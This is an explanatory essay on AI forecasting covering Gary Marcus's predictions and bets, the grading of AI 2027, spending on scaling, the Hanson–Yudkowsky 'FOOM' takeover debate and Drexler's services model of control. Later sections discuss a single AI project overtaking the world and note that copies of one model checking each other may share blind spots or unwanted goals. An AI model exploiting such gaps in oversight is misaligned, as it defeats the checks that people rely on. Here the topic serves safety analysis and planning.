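Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which Nautilus published in March 2022, is probably the skeptics' best-known prediction. Marcus wrote that deep learning might already be running into limits to scaling, though he gave no date by which progress would stop. He cited signs of trouble with toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also described a late 2021 contest to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by a score of 3 to 1.

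The warning was badly wrong about reasoning. Wiblin reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index rose steadily from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast once reasoning models arrived. Marcus was partly right about truthfulness, since some leading models still often guess when they don't know an answer. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, though it had also suggested that the limits were close. The narrower claim about scaling has held up better, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning produced much of the later progress.

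Marcus has done better when betting against specific dates. Elon Musk, reasoning from the growth of AI hardware, guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet against it in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Marcus would have won, since even the best agent in late 2025 failed almost all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar mistake in 2016, when he said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. In 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

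Two of Marcus's other bets are not due yet. In his open letter to Musk, he offered $100,000 against AGI by 2029, and other people soon raised the total to $500,000. Marcus would lose if a single system could do at least three of these five things:

- explain what is going on in a film
- answer questions about a novel reliably
- cook competently in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
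- convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check

Marcus's prediction about the kitchen looks like his safest, since as of November 2026 no model could finish a whole job with a realistic robot body. His prediction about proofs looks much less safe. OpenAI's model produced checkable code for nearly half of its October papers, although those proofs were its own and not arbitrary ones from the literature.

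The other bet is with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage agreed in December 2024 on ten tasks, none of them physical, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so the bet makes financial sense for him only if he is at least 91% confident. Three of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. Even if AI can do the other seven, it must do at least one of these for Brundage to win. The bet could well depend on whether an AI's mathematical results count as a scientific discovery.

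Some forecasts by supporters of scaling can also now be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 was about 65% as fast as their scenario had predicted, and they raised this to about 75% in July 2026. They had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. They slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualized revenue, which reached about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. They graded their own work, and their first estimate would have been 75% if they had averaged over individual predictions instead of categories.

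Anthropic made a more ambitious forecast in March 2025, that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues). By December 2026 AI had settled famous open problems in mathematics, but the best model still fell short of professionals on most freelance projects. It is too early to judge the forecast.

Less optimistic forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 many people in the industry thought useful agents would require continual learning or a major new architecture. Within two months agents were doing substantial projects, and Wiblin knows of no progress on either in that time. More data, computation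 and reinforcement learning had made mistakes rare enough for agents to complete longer tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that every gap in today's models is a separate requirement for AGI, though some may be.

### Where the money goes

Investors are mostly betting on scale. Wiblin puts capital spending on AI at about $600 billion in 2026, or $1.6 billion a day. AMI Labs, LeCun's world-model company, raised $1.03 billion in a single round, equal to about 15 hours of that spending. According to TechSpot, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI report, criticized "the vast investments in scaling".

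The comparison exaggerates the imbalance. Data centers also serve paying customers, and their chips can train both LLMs and world models. A company that buys chips is therefore partly protected if AGI needs a new kind of neural network, but much less so if the missing method runs poorly on those chips, as graph neural networks do.

The spending is also weak evidence that scaling will work. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing most often make the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts are not independent. A company may also spend heavily because it fears what would happen if a competitor reached AGI first, even if it thinks this is unlikely.

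Research priorities depend heavily on whether AI can discover missing methods. If it can, building a good AI researcher first may be the quickest way to get better memory or causal reasoning. If it can't, governments and foundations have a stronger case for supporting many small groups with different ideas, because companies racing to scale have little reason to support them.

### Many small tools or a few deep insights

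In a 2008 debate about AI safety on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended on a few deep insights. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have been to the Moon, so a modest change in design can make an enormous difference. An AI that understood its own design could improve it, then use its greater intelligence to find further improvements. He thought this process could take weeks or even hours, a scenario that became known as "FOOM". The first project to build such an AI might face no serious rival, and its makers would have to get the AI's goals right on the first try.

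Hanson replied that most innovation consists of many small improvements, which firms copy, sell or adapt from each other. He thought a capable mind needed a large stock of knowledge and tools, and he defended Cyc's attempt to supply one. A single project would then struggle to get far ahead, because it would depend on advances made elsewhere. Hanson accepted that AI might make the economy double within weeks or months, but he expected many organizations to share the growth. People could then correct mistakes along the way and rely on laws and competition to limit any one system's power.

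When AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch in 2017, Yudkowsky saw support for his view because a fairly simple design had quickly surpassed what people had learned about Go over centuries. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow game and a mind able to do many jobs would need many more tools.

Language models provide some evidence for each of their views. A few general techniques produced a very wide range of abilities, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, and hand-written knowledge like Cyc's played little part. But the models needed a vast amount of human text and improved over years, and OpenAI and Anthropic score similarly on tests such as ARC-AGI-2. So far, a simple method has not led to a sudden or concentrated takeoff. That could change if AI comes to do most AI research, because a company could pull ahead internally before outsiders saw the results.

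Needing many parts does not guarantee gradual progress either. Suppose a job requires five abilities, and a system is 99% reliable at four of them and 5% reliable at the fifth. It will finish about 5% of jobs. Raising the fifth ability to 99% lets it finish about 95%, so a single advance would look like a sudden leap. Goertzel expects something similar from cognitive synergy. Hanson's argument is strongest if each part is useful on its own, because firms can then sell that part and others can adapt to it before the next part arrives.

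The word "gradual" can also be misleading. Sarma and colleagues use the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Others expect bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory to put a decade or more between AI that can automate research and AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. This applies the earlier calculation about missing advances to the period after AGI.

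### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether general intelligence had to belong to a single agent. He imagined a large collection of AI services, each built for a limited task such as translating documents, designing circuits or checking designs. Some services would develop new ones on request. Together, the services could then learn to do almost anything, although no single service would have broad goals.

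AI could still speed up AI research under this arrangement. One service might propose a better training method, another might test it, and people would decide whether to use it. Drexler thought dividing the work this way would make powerful AI easier to control, because each service would have a narrow job, limited resources and other services to check its work. The arrangement would not prevent people from misusing the services or combining them into an agent with broad goals.

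Critics replied that users would want such agents, because one system that understands a whole project can act faster than a person coordinating dozens of services. Developments since then mostly support the critics on this point. Companies now sell general models that write code, answer legal questions and control robots, and DeepSeek merged its specialists into one network. But Drexler's controls do not require a different model for each job. A harness can give one copy of a general model permission to edit a file and have another copy check the change. However, copies of the same model may share the same blind spots or unwanted goals, so their checks are less independent than those of services built by different teams.

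### Planning without knowing the answer

If a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, there is little time to develop new safety methods. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make such a system share human goals, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If AGI needs several more human discoveries, the downsides of a long pause now would be larger relative to its benefits, and safety researchers might spend years studying a design that later ones will replace. LeCun's design, for instance, would let researchers inspect a separate module for the agent's basic drives, while in an LLM they have to look for its goals among billions of weights.

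Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for both possibilities and agreeing in advance on what would make people change their plans. They suggest abandoning the assumptions behind long timelines if AI automates more than half of AI research or completes software projects of several weeks without help. Either would be informative whatever method the AI used. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that by early 2026 agents had already written a browser and a C compiler, work that would take people weeks or months, though the results were imperfect.
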